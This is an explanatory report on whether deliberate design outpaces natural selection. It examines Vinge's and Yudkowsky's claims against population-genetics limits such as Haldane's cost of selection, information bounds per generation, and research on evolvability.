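# Is Deliberate Design Faster Than Natural Selection, and by How Much?

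## The claim that design beats selection, and the two processes it compares

Natural selection and deliberate design both produce intricate things that work. Natural selection, which produced eyes, wings and enzymes, is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common, with no plan or goal. Deliberate design, which produced cameras, aircraft and software, is improvement by an agent that predicts what a change will do before making it. Writers on technology have compared the two since at least the 1960s, and many conclude that design is faster by a very large factor. Some say thousands of times faster, and others tell anecdotes that imply a factor of billions or more.

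The comparison matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some writers use it as the first step in a longer argument. They argue that people improve things much faster than selection does because people can think ahead, and that a machine better at thinking ahead would therefore improve things faster than people do.

### How natural selection works

Selection acts on a population, a group of organisms that breed among themselves or, in the case of bacteria, compete for the same food. It depends on heredity, which makes offspring resemble their parents because they receive copies of their parents' genes. The copying is very accurate but not perfect, and a change in the copy is called a mutation. Biologists call mutation a form of blind variation because mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism.

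In biology, fitness means the number of offspring an organism leaves. An animal that is strong, healthy and long-lived but leaves few young has low fitness. Biologists express the advantage of a variant as its selection coefficient, *s*. If *s* = 0.03, animals with the variant leave 103 young for every 100 left by the same number of animals without it.

If one mouse in a population of 100,000 is born with such a mutation, chance matters more than the mutation's benefit for the first few generations. An owl may eat that mouse before it breeds, and most helpful mutations disappear through accidents like this. If the line survives, the number of carriers grows by about 3% a generation, doubling roughly every 23 generations. The process ends at fixation, when every member of the population carries the mutation. A generation is the average time from a parent's birth to its offspring's, which is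 a few months for mice, about 25 years for people, and half an hour or less for some bacteria with plenty of food.

Natural selection tests a mutation only through the life of the mouse that carries it. Nothing checks before the mouse is born whether the mutation would help it.

### How design works

A designer proposes a change, predicts its effect, tests it and revises. An engineer planning a footbridge might propose a beam of a certain depth, calculate that it would sag too far under a crowd, and try a deeper one before any steel is cut. The engineer then tests a model or the bridge itself, and uses the result to revise the beam or, sometimes, the method of calculation. In natural selection, mutation roughly corresponds to proposing a change and survival to testing it. Nothing corresponds to prediction, which lets a designer reject a bad idea with a page of arithmetic.

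How much a designer can predict varies a great deal. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a philosophical book on the future of technology, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem pointed out that engineers whose theory lags behind their practice work much as evolution does, by trial and error. For example, the German engineers who built the V2 rocket had no theory of supersonic flight, so they found its shape by repeatedly testing models in a wind tunnel. Lem remarks that the right formula would have made all those models unnecessary. But he thought such inventors' search still had a direction, even if it zigzagged, because they learned from each failure which way was wrong.

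Lem also noticed a difference unrelated to prediction. An engineer can stop a faulty machine, take it apart and rebuild it on another principle. A lineage of animals has to keep surviving and reproducing while it changes, so every change has to serve the generation in which it appears, and none can spread merely because it would be useful in a million years.

### The claim as its authors made it

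Lem's chapter on the "two evolutions", biological and technical, is the earliest comparison in this report, and it compares methods more than rates. He calls evolution a blind designer with more failures than successes, and attributes its apparent perfection to the great amount of space and time it has had. He notes that new designs in both biology and technology begin as poor copies of old ones. The first birds were feathered lizards, and the first cars were coaches without horses. He also thought that both processes have a maximum speed. Even if the Americans had spent two hundred billion dollars on the Moon landing instead of twenty, they would not have arrived within six months.

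The best-known figure for the gap came nearly thirty years later, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can model the world in their heads and run "what-if's" on it, so "we can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could".

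Vinge limits his claim to "many problems" and gives no worked example or calculation to support "thousands". He uses the comparison as an analogy to introduce his next claim, that computers will run those simulations much faster and put people into a regime as different from their past as they are from the lower animals. He then quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

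The economist Robin Hanson challenged Vinge's second step early, in a 1998 mailing-list debate about Vinge's paper (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He observed that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although the processors involved, human brains, ran at the same speed throughout. Hal Finney answered that many factors affect the rate of progress and that powerful computers could still add to it. That seems fair, but it implies that the speed of progress is not simply proportional to the speed of thought. The exchange does not affect Vinge's first step, from selection to human thought.

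Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the case with figures in a 2007 essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, now on the site Read the Sequences. By his figures, a mutation with a 3% advantage that spreads to the whole of a population of 100,000 takes an average of 768 generations to do so. A gene spreads only through its own reproduction, he explains, as if Henry Ford had to build one car, sell it, buy parts for 1.01 cars, and repeat this until he reached a million. An adaptation with several parts is slower still, because a gene that is useful only in the presence of another gains little until that other gene is common. He contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon, and attributes the difference to several abilities, including foresight.

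He also reports that the biologist Cynthia Kenyon said at a dinner that a graduate student can do things in an hour which evolution "could not do in a billion years". People often repeat this as a ratio, which would be about nine trillion, some ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than Vinge's. But Kenyon said "could not", so her claim is about what selection can do at all, rather than how fast it works. The remark is also second-hand and comes with no example, so it deserves little weight.

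The programmer's afternoon is the more serious comparison. If a hundred parts had to reach fixation one after another, and each took a thousand generations, the round figure Yudkowsky uses, the process would take roughly 100,000 generations. For an animal with a human generation time, that is 2.5 million years, more than four billion times as long as a five-hour afternoon. For a bacterium that divides every half hour, it is under six years, only ten thousand times as long. The estimated speed advantage of design therefore differs by a factor of more than 100,000 between the two organisms.

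The two processes also have different endpoints. At fixation, every member of the population has the new mechanism, whereas at the end of the afternoon the programmer has one copy on one computer. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this when he adds that the programmer then posts the code to the Internet. Fast copying is a second advantage, and it would help just as much if the programmer had found the code by accident.

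### Orgel's rule

Biologists have a proverb to the contrary, "Evolution is cleverer than you are." It is the second of two rules named after Leslie Orgel (1927–2007), a British chemist who spent the later part of his career on the origin of life. His colleague Francis Crick seems to have helped make it famous. According to an obituary from the Salk Institute (2007), where both men worked, Crick jokingly credited Orgel with it. In the memoir *Leslie E. Orgel*, Dunitz and Joyce (2013), who had both worked with Orgel, trace the rules to experiments on evolution in the test tube.

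In one of these, which Orgel published with Sol Spiegelman and others in 1970, the researchers repeatedly copied the genetic material of a virus, a strand of RNA, in the presence of ethidium bromide, a molecule that interferes with the copying. The original strands could not replicate at an ethidium concentration of 60 micromolar. After evolving, the strands replicated readily at 100 micromolar, and they had come to need ethidium to replicate at their best.

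Researchers who evolve molecules have a saying for such results: "You get what you select for." Dunitz and Joyce call it a corollary of Orgel's second rule, because anyone as clever as evolution would know how to select for what they wanted. They take the rule to mean that evolution is a better designer than any "intelligent designer", and that its twists are hard to predict, let alone outwit. The rule makes no claim about speed, so a biologist can accept it and also accept Vinge's claim about problems solved thousands of times faster.

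### Four different claims

The two sides misunderstand each other partly because "design beats selection" can mean at least four things. It can mean that design takes less time, or that it needs fewer trials, where a trial is one variant that has to be built and tested. It can mean that design reaches parts of the design space, the set of all possible designs for a thing, that selection cannot reach because no series of small useful steps leads there. It can also mean that the finished products are better.

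Selection and design are easy to tell apart. If a factory spilled a new solvent, people might look for an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) to break it down. On one lab bench, bacteria in a flask could feed on the solvent and slowly adapt to it, while at the next bench a team of chemists worked on the same problem.

The chemists might beat the bacteria on time but not on number of trials. They could run a computer simulation through more random variants in a week than the flask holds in a year, and pick out the one that works. They would have needed more trials than the bacteria, though each would have taken very little effort. Or they could need fewer trials but more time. If they reasoned their way to ten candidates, each took six months to make, and only the tenth worked, they would need five years. The bacteria may have finished in one year, after trillions of cell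 divisions.

Reach, the range of designs a process can arrive at, is also a separate measure. If the chemists build their enzyme around a metal that living cells do not use, they have made something the bacteria would never have evolved. But it may have taken them twenty years and hundreds of failed attempts, and the enzyme may work rather badly. Real technologies often work badly at first. Lem says that the first aeroplane could barely lift itself off the ground and that early mechanical vehicles were slower than horses. Reach also varies within engineering, since Lem argues that trial and error is enough to build a dynamo but that nobody could build an atomic reactor without theory.

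The chemists might take longer than selection in the flask, discard more candidates, and search the same region of design space, yet still finish with a better enzyme because they kept going. Selection for a faster enzyme stops once extra speed brings no extra offspring, whereas the chemists continue until they are satisfied or run out of money.

The authors take different positions on these four claims. Vinge's sentence is about time. Yudkowsky argues for all four, though on quality he concedes that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Lem would have agreed with that concession. He thought selection blind, short-sighted and wasteful, but he still judged the "technology" of living matter to be far above human engineering, at least for the time being. Orgel's rule, as Dunitz and Joyce explain it, conflicts with the claim about quality. It also casts some doubt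 on the claim about trials, since a designer who cannot foresee what a change will do has to try more changes.

Vinge recognized that running a mind faster does not by itself extend what it can understand. Later in the same paper, he distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from a stronger kind that differs in more than speed. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living".

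## How fast natural selection can spread and accumulate improvements

### One helpful mutation

In an example from Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences, a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage in a population of 100,000 has about a 6% chance of reaching fixation, which means spreading to the whole population. If it does, it takes 768 generations on average. The essay gives the chance of fixation as about 2*s* and the average time as about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *s* is the fitness advantage, *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

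The essay credits the chance of fixation to a 1927 paper by J. B. S. Haldane, a British geneticist. The usual derivation assumes that each carrier leaves a random number of young, 1 + *s* on average, and defines *p* as the chance that a line founded by one carrier survives for good. The line dies out only if every one of the founder's young starts a line that also dies out, which gives the equation 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, the solution is close to 2*s*. The population size does not appear because the mutation is likely to be lost only while it has few carriers. Once it has a hundred, it is almost certain to spread, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

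Yudkowsky takes the formula for time to fixation from a molecular evolution textbook. It works like compound interest, with the ratio of carriers to non-carriers growing by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. That ratio has to rise from 1:100,000 to 100,000:1, a factor of *N* × *N*, which is why the formula contains 2 ln(*N*). The mutation takes 384 generations to spread from one mouse to half the population, and another 384 to spread to the other half.

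Neither formula includes the wait for the mutation to appear. Yudkowsky uses a copying error rate of one in a hundred million per base (a single letter of DNA) per generation. At that rate, a particular mutation turns up about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million, and each time it has only a 6% chance. The average wait for a copy that will spread is therefore about 1,700 generations, which is longer than the spread itself. The same arithmetic for other populations, counting one copy of the gene per animal, gives:

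| Population | Average wait for a copy that will spread (generations) | Time to spread (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 17,000 | 768 |
| 1 million | about 1,700 | 921 |
| 10 million | about 170 | 1,075 |
| 100 million | about 17 | 1,228 |

So 768 generations is optimistic for a small population that needs one particular mutation. It is more reasonable if many different mutations would work, or if some animals already carry the variant when a change in the environment makes it useful.

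The formula for the chance of fixation, 2*s*, also holds only when *s* is small but well above 1/*N*, since even a useless mutation has a 1-in-*N* chance of spreading by luck. In a herd of 100, a mutation with *s* = 0.001 has about a 1% chance, although 2*s* is only 0.2%. The formula also assumes that family sizes vary only by chance. If a few males father most of the young, the chance of fixation drops. Finally, it assumes that no other helpful mutation is spreading nearby on the same chromosome, which matters a great deal once there is more than one thing to improve.

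### Changes in series and changes in parallel

The programmer in Yudkowsky's comparison wrote a hundred parts that all depended on one another, which is about the worst case for selection. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B confers a 5% advantage, but only on animals that also have gene A. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading to the whole population is 0.1%. So A has to spread first, then B, then an improved version of A that relies on B, and so on for perhaps several million years.

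Yudkowsky has B wait until A is fixed, and that overstates the delay. When A has reached half the population, B's average advantage is already 2.5% and its chance of fixation about 5%. B can start its own climb while A is still displacing the last non-carriers. Overlap of this kind might halve the length of a long chain, but it would not turn 100,000 generations into 1,000. (If A were useless without B as well, the pair would lie across a fitness valley, which is a different problem from slowness.)

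Mutations that help independently can spread at the same time. For example, one might give a mouse thicker fur, another better hearing and a third a more efficient liver. If the mutations have already arisen, a hundred such improvements could all reach fixation in not much more than the 768 generations that one takes.

Natural selection can accumulate many improvements at once, but this works well only with sex. Bacteria reproduce asexually, so when two bacteria acquire different helpful mutations, their descendants compete and one mutation is usually lost. When many mutations compete, the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of the population size, according to *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018). Increasing the population from a million cells to a hundred million might then speed adaptation up by about a third. If mutations spread one at a time without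 interfering, the same increase would make adaptation a hundred times faster.

Sexual species avoid much of this through recombination, the shuffling of the parents' genes that can put the fur mutation and the hearing mutation into the same mouse. But neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to travel together. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated how much this slows adaptation in a best case where every mutation is beneficial. They found that interference limits the rate to about one fixation per centimorgan per 200 generations, beyond which it rises only very slowly. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that recombination splits in about 1% of offspring, so a genome of 3,000 centimorgans could fix about 15 mutations per generation. Yudkowsky's chain fixes one per thousand generations, a rate about 15,000 times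 lower. Real species have fewer helpful mutations available than the model assumes, so they may never approach this limit. Still, the gap shows how much the rate depends on whether the improvements depend on one another.

### Haldane's cost of selection

In *The cost of natural selection*, Haldane (1957) asked how many such replacements a population can sustain. He reasoned that a variant replaces another only if the animals without it leave fewer descendants. He called the extra deaths among those animals selective deaths, and counted offspring that were never born as deaths too.

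In a population of 100,000 mice, when a mutation with a selective advantage of *s* = 0.03 is still rare, nearly 3,000 mice a generation die for lack of it. The number falls as the mutation spreads. The total is about *N* × ln(1/*p*₀), where *N* is the population size and *p*₀ is the fraction of carriers at the start. The total doesn't depend on *s*, because under stronger selection more mice die per generation, but for proportionally fewer generations. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, work through Haldane's numbers. With a starting frequency of one in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population for an organism with one copy of each gene, and 18.4 times for a typical case in an animal with two copies. Haldane thought 20 to 30 times the population was realistic in nature and used 30.

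From the limited evidence available in the 1950s, Haldane judged that most species could not sustain selective deaths of more than about 10% of the population per generation over the long term. If each replacement requires selective deaths totaling 30 times the population, a species that loses a tenth of its population to selection each generation can complete one replacement every 300 generations.

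Haldane does not seem to have found this alarming. He wrote in his summary that the result "accords with the observed slowness of evolution", a line quoted in *ReMine Strikes Back* (2008), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb that responds to one of the creationists who have used his figure to argue against evolution. The problem became known as Haldane's dilemma only when biologists compared proteins between species and found that they had changed faster than his limit allowed. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of these changes were neutral and spread by chance, so the limit did not apply to them. That resolved the problem for a while, but as Matheson and colleagues point out, selection drove a large share of the changes according to recent work, so Haldane's argument needs an answer other than neutrality.

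The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith answered that one death can count towards many replacements. He imagined truncation selection, in which the least fit half of the population dies each generation. A mouse that lacks ten helpful variants is more likely to fall in the bottom half, and its death removes all ten inferior versions at once. The geneticist John Sved made a similar argument. Matheson and colleagues point out that Maynard Smith assumed the surviving half could always breed enough to refill the population, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from counting each death towards several replacements and how much from unlimited breeding.

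A related reply is that selection can act through deaths that would happen anyway. If a poison kills every animal without a resistance gene, selection is "hard", and those deaths come on top of the usual ones. But if a wood has room for 100 oaks and receives 10,000 acorns, 9,900 of them will fail whatever their genes. Selection is then "soft", and affects only which acorns fail. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* argues that the paradox arises because population geneticists habitually model only hard selection. That seems right for oaks, but it helps less for animals with few young, which have fewer surplus deaths through which selection can act.

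The geneticist Warren Ewens found an error in the second half of Haldane's calculation. Haldane had measured the average animal against an ideal one that carried every helpful variant then spreading. If a hundred variants are each at 50%, the chance that a given animal has all of them is one in 2¹⁰⁰, so the ideal animal doesn't exist. Ewens compared the average with the fittest animal likely to be alive, which in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With the same 10% limit and *s* = 0.01, this gives one replacement about every 20 generations instead of every 300.

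Ewens's correction does not change Haldane's death count, and Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each derived a limit from that count without using an ideal animal. If each adult produces *k* young that survive accidents unrelated to their genes, selection can remove only the surplus, *k* − 1. The shortest spacing between replacements is then ln(1/*p*₀)/ln(*k*) generations, where *p*₀ is the starting frequency of the favored gene. With Haldane's starting frequency, the spacing is 97 generations for *k* = 1.1, which corresponds to his 10%, and 13 for *k* = 2. So there is a limit, but its size depends on the 10% figure, which Matheson and colleagues say later authors kept using largely without challenge.

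They tested it with data from an earlier experiment that grew 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, in eight combinations of place, water and crowding. The share of deaths that were selective ranged from 8.5% to 95%, with the highest values in dry, crowded plots in Madrid. These were not natural conditions, and a plant that makes so many seeds may not tell us much about animals that have few offspring, such as elephants. Matheson and colleagues also conclude that no general formula for the limit exists when selection acts at more than one stage of life. Still, the figure of 300 generations now seems to follow from one cautious guess. P. J. Darlington Jr. reached a more conservative conclusion after comparing six hypothetical cases. He agreed that Haldane had overestimated the cost of selection, but thought it still high enough that most species are never fully adapted, only slightly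 better adapted than their competitors.

### How many bits per generation

Counting replacements treats a tiny improvement in fur the same as a large one in the eye. An alternative is to count information in bits, where one bit of selection eliminates half of the possibilities. If two parents have four young and only the fittest two breed, selection has supplied one bit. With sixteen young and still only two breeding, it has supplied three.

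*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists Kimura among the first to treat selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment. In a 1961 paper, he concluded that a species gains at most about one bit per generation, if a generation is the time the population takes to double. His reasoning is close to Haldane's. Fixing a variant that starts in one animal out of 10,000 singles out one possibility in 10,000, a gain of 13.3 bits. Haldane's cost for the same variant was 9.2, which is the same quantity in natural rather than base-2 logarithms.

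In a 1995 paper that Maynard Smith refereed, Robert Worden argued that the limit also holds for sexual species. He measured what he called genetic information in the phenotype, which is everything observable about an organism. For eye color, a species with only blue eyes has one more bit of this information than a species split evenly between blue and brown. He concluded that a species whose mating pairs have *n* young on average gains at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation in the long run, or one bit if they have four young. All the traits under selection share this gain, so the brain, for example, would get only a fraction of a bit.

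In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. He modelled a genome as a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, in agreement with Kimura. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

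The square root comes from the spread of a bell curve. In a population with random genomes of 10,000 bits, the average animal has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good bits. The survivors are more alike, but recombination between them restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain a similar amount. Without recombination, the young are nearly copies of their parents, and the spread has to come from new mutations. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, Worden's round figure for humans, the limit would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

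Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, rejects MacKay's additive model of fitness. He argues that whether a protein works depends on how it folds, so good letters in one part of its gene cannot be expected to make up for bad ones elsewhere. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness should at least be a product of their contributions, which is zero if any one of them is zero. He also objects that MacKay's model does not define the information that shows up in the organism.

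Some of this is persuasive, since nobody thinks that a new protein gets steadily better as the letters of a random sequence are corrected independently. But the point about products is a problem only for all-or-nothing parts. MacKay's model depends only on which animals rank in the top half, and ranking animals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. If better versions of several enzymes each raise fitness by 1%, their effects combine almost exactly as MacKay assumes.

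In Worden's example, a new trait, such as an organ for sensing electric fields, needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. No animal would have all 40 bits by chance, so he divides them into ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in sixteen has the first stage by chance, and spreading it to half the population takes about 130 generations. Then the second stage can begin. The ten stages take 1,300 generations in total, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can think of no way for recombination to speed this up, and he is right for this example, because he assumed that each stage can begin only after the previous one has spread. If the ten stages were useful separately, recombination would let them spread together, and the total would be closer to 130 generations.

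MacKay also objected that in Worden's model, an animal's genes set its chance of having young regardless of its competitors. Worden calls the issue a red herring, but it is the same difference between hard and soft selection that mattered a good deal to Haldane's limit.

### Population size and variation in fitness

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define the information selection adds by how much more likely it makes certain genomes than chance alone would. Their theorem covers sexual and asexual populations with many competing mutations, and does not assume that the mutations' effects add up.

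According to the theorem, the information gained per generation is at most *k* × *N* × *C*. *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and is at most the variance in fitness divided by ln 2. If every individual had the same expected number of young, *C* would be zero and selection could add no information.

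The factor of *N* is surprising because Kimura and Worden had found limits close to *C* itself, which are thousands of times lower for a population of thousands. Hledík and colleagues explain the difference by the strength of selection. If selection is so strong that only the carriers of a new mutation breed, the mutation reaches fixation in one generation, and the cost equals the information gained. The earlier calculations resemble this case. A very slight advantage adds almost no cost in any one generation, but it still makes the mutation more likely to reach fixation, which would otherwise depend on chance alone. With weak selection, a population can gain up to *N* bits for each unit of cost.

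They illustrate the bound with a population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could in principle specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They say this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains. Real species may be far below the limit.

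More information does not always mean a better organism either. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves, for a very general model of reproducing types, that the speed at which selection updates information equals the variance in fitness. But it warns that this variance guarantees change, not progress. If competitors and the environment keep changing, a species may have to gain information just to keep up.

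### The 25-megabyte genome

Selection adds information, but it also has to remove copying errors, which destroy information. In his November 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to calculate the most information that selection can protect from these errors.

He started from about one bit of selection per generation for mammals and an old principle of population genetics, "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation that always kills its carrier causes one death. One that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death, but on average it still causes one. Every meaningful base therefore takes the same amount of selection to protect, however important it is. At one error per hundred million bases, one bit of selection protects about a hundred million bases. At two bits a base, that is 25 megabytes, or about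 a thirtieth of the three billion bases in the human genome.

Yudkowsky checked this with a short program in which each pair of parents had four young and the fitter half of the population survived. The results did not match his calculation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, rewrote the program in a faster language and found that the amount of information selection could protect grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, selection could protect many times more information than the whole genome holds. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that his calculation had failed.

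The mistake is to assume that each harmful mutation takes a separate death to remove, when one death can remove many. Maynard Smith had pointed out the same mistake to Haldane's followers. Suppose the average animal carries 10,000 slightly harmful mutations. With random mating, the standard deviation is about 100, so removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about 80. Each generation can therefore add about 80 new harmful mutations per animal without raising the average.

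Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* derives the same inverse-square law mathematically. Watkins imagines an imprisoned geneticist who can send messages only by breeding and releasing fruit flies, one of which a friend catches to read its genome. The longest message she can reliably send is the most information that selection can maintain in a genome against mutation. This maximum grows as 1/*u*² with sexual reproduction, where *u* is the mutation rate, but only as about log(*N*)/*u* without it. The sexual result requires a population of more than about 1/(4*u*), which for mammals is 25 million, far more than the 10,000 that Hledík and colleagues use for their human estimate.

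Small populations can still far exceed Yudkowsky's bound by spreading information thinly across many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each under very weak selection. No gene was reliably in its better state, and each held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, with almost no loss of offspring. It is unknown whether real genomes store much information this way.

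Something like Yudkowsky's bound holds for species without sex, where the limit is roughly proportional to 1/*u*. The "one mutation, one death" arithmetic also suits many microbes. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) explain why it fails for people. If each harmful mutation reduced fitness by 0.1%, about 90% of cells in a typical population of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would carry none. No human has ever been free of harmful mutations, so the theory compares people with an ideal person who cannot exist, much as Haldane had compared animals with an ideal animal.

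Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but still thought that selection gains about one bit per generation on average, because that seemed to fit the observed pace of evolution. He also still thought that most human DNA is junk. That view has independent support from an estimate, cited by Hledík and colleagues, that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome. But 8.2% is about 250 million bases, two and a half times as many as his bound allowed.

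Yudkowsky wanted the bound to answer the objection that selection, after 3.85 billion years, must have accumulated more than human intelligence can match. If mammals had filled their 25 megabytes long ago, most of that time would have gone into replacing old information with new. The biologist George Williams had argued for the same conclusion in 1966 without the arithmetic, and Yudkowsky recommended citing him instead. Yudkowsky also remarked that there is no reason to think a dog more complex than a dinosaur. That may well be true, but nobody has measured it, and Hledík and colleagues say that more work is needed before anyone can estimate the information in a real organism's genome.

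## Whether natural selection improves its own search

The speed limits so far assume a fixed supply of helpful mutations. But a mutation changes only DNA, and its effect on the body depends on how the animal develops from an egg. Genes control development, so development evolves too. If it evolved so that random changes to DNA produced useful changes to the body more often, selection would find improvements faster at the same mutation rate, without any foresight.

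A lineage's evolvability is its capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in 1996 that the mapping from genes to bodies itself evolves, which changes what later mutations can do. In an interview by Sridhar (2025), *Revisiting Kirschner & Gerhart 1998*, the cell biologist Marc Kirschner said the mapping needs study because random changes to genes often produce an animal that works, whereas random changes to the words of a novel produce gibberish.

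### Bodies that adjust to their own mutations

Past evolution can make a problem easier or harder for natural selection to solve. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, the computer scientist Richard Watson illustrates this with limb length. Suppose a grazing animal would do better if it were taller. If genes set the length of each limb separately, growing taller takes several mutations, and an animal with longer forelegs and ordinary hind legs may be worse off than before. If one mutation lengthens all four legs together, every small increase can help. Mutations can also change whether the limbs vary together, so earlier selection can make later selection easier.

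A longer leg also needs longer muscles, blood vessels and nerves, but it does not need a separate mutation for each. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, trace this to several properties of animal cells. In weak linkage, a signal only triggers a response that the cells can already make, as when extra growth hormone at an embryo's limb bud triggers growth of the whole limb. In exploratory behavior, nerves and vessels grow out in many directions and persist where they reach something to connect to. The basic machinery of cells has changed little across the animal kingdom, and much of what evolves is when and where cells use it. Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, argue that, as a result, a workable new trait takes fewer mutations and fewer mutations are lethal.

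This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with the programmer, in which each of a hundred interdependent parts needed its own mutation. A longer leg would need a similar series of mutations if every muscle and nerve had to evolve its new length separately, but development combines many of those changes into a single step.

Modularity helps in a different way, by limiting the damage a mutation can do. If the genes that shape a finch's beak have little effect elsewhere, a mutation can change the beak without harming the feet. Organisms have many such semi-independent parts, but designs produced by simulated evolution usually do not, as the forum post *Evolution of Modularity* points out.

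### Learning from past environments

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon offered an explanation for that difference. They evolved small logic circuits on a computer and found that modules appeared when the task kept changing but always consisted of the same kinds of subtask. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon asked whether circuits with such a history also evolve faster afterwards.

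Each circuit had four inputs and one output, and its wiring was encoded in a string of bits that could mutate. Its fitness was the share of all possible input combinations for which it gave the correct output. The inputs were grouped into two pairs, and one task was to report whether the inputs in at least one pair differed. Some populations faced this task throughout, while for others the task changed every 20 generations, for example by requiring the inputs in one pair to match instead of differ. The simulations ran for 100,000 generations.

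Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing tasks could often adapt to a switch in a single generation, through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved on a fixed task needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to a new one. The faster populations had evolved what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, positions where one mutation converts a whole module from one function to another.

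That is only memory, since these populations had met the tasks before. They also generalized, but only to new problems built like the old ones. The researchers tested this with tasks that required one module to do something it had never done. When they mixed the two kinds of population half and half, descendants of those with a changing history took over in about 70% of runs. On random tasks that did not divide into the same modules, each kind won about equally often. In a second model, which evolved folded RNA molecules, a changing history helped with new combinations of familiar parts but not with an unfamiliar part.

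The adaptable circuits used more components than the task required. When the task stopped changing and smaller circuits had even a slight advantage, the populations lost their adaptability within a few tens of generations. Whether modules emerge also depends on how the modeler represents mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular tasks produce modular structure if mutations multiply the strengths of interactions, but not if they add to them. According to its abstract, multiplication is the more realistic choice, which supports the theory.

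Watson, who developed the comparison between evolution and learning with the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, thinks results like these show more than a resemblance. Selection strengthens or weakens the regulatory connections between genes in whichever direction raises fitness, just as training adjusts the connections in a neural network in whichever direction raises the reward. If a set of genes was repeatedly useful together, selection tends to strengthen the connections between them, and a later mutation can then turn on the whole set. Watson concludes that gene networks evolve the way neural networks learn, and that evolution can get better at evolving with experience.

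The comparison is about how the improvement works, not how fast it is, since selection still needs generations to adjust a connection. Watson also says explicitly that no "thinking ahead" takes place. A trained network does well on problems like those it trained on, and Parter's circuits show the same pattern.

### Mutating more, or mutating in the right place

A cruder way to obtain more useful variants is to produce more variants of every kind. In a long-running experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, six evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original after losing part of their ability to repair DNA, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Most of the six later evolved lower rates, which makes sense because a bacterium that mutates faster everywhere accumulates harmful mutations along with helpful ones.

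Some disease-causing bacteria avoid most of that harm by mutating fast only in certain genes. The microbiologist Richard Moxon and his colleagues call these genes contingency loci, and *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* describes how they work. Each contains a short sequence repeated several times in a row. The machinery that copies DNA can slip on these repeats and add or drop a copy. The change can switch the gene off, and another slip can switch it back on. If the gene affects the bacterium's surface, some descendants will always look different to the host's immune system.

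### The objection that selection cannot plan

None of this explains how selection could favor evolvability, since selection acts only on present advantage. Suppose one mouse in a thousand is born with a new mutation that lets it leave 3% more young, and some gene raises that to two in a thousand. On average, mice with the gene leave 0.003% more young. In a population of 10,000, chance would outweigh such a small advantage. Sexual reproduction would also soon separate the gene from the helpful mutations it had caused, and if the gene did any appreciable harm, selection would remove it.

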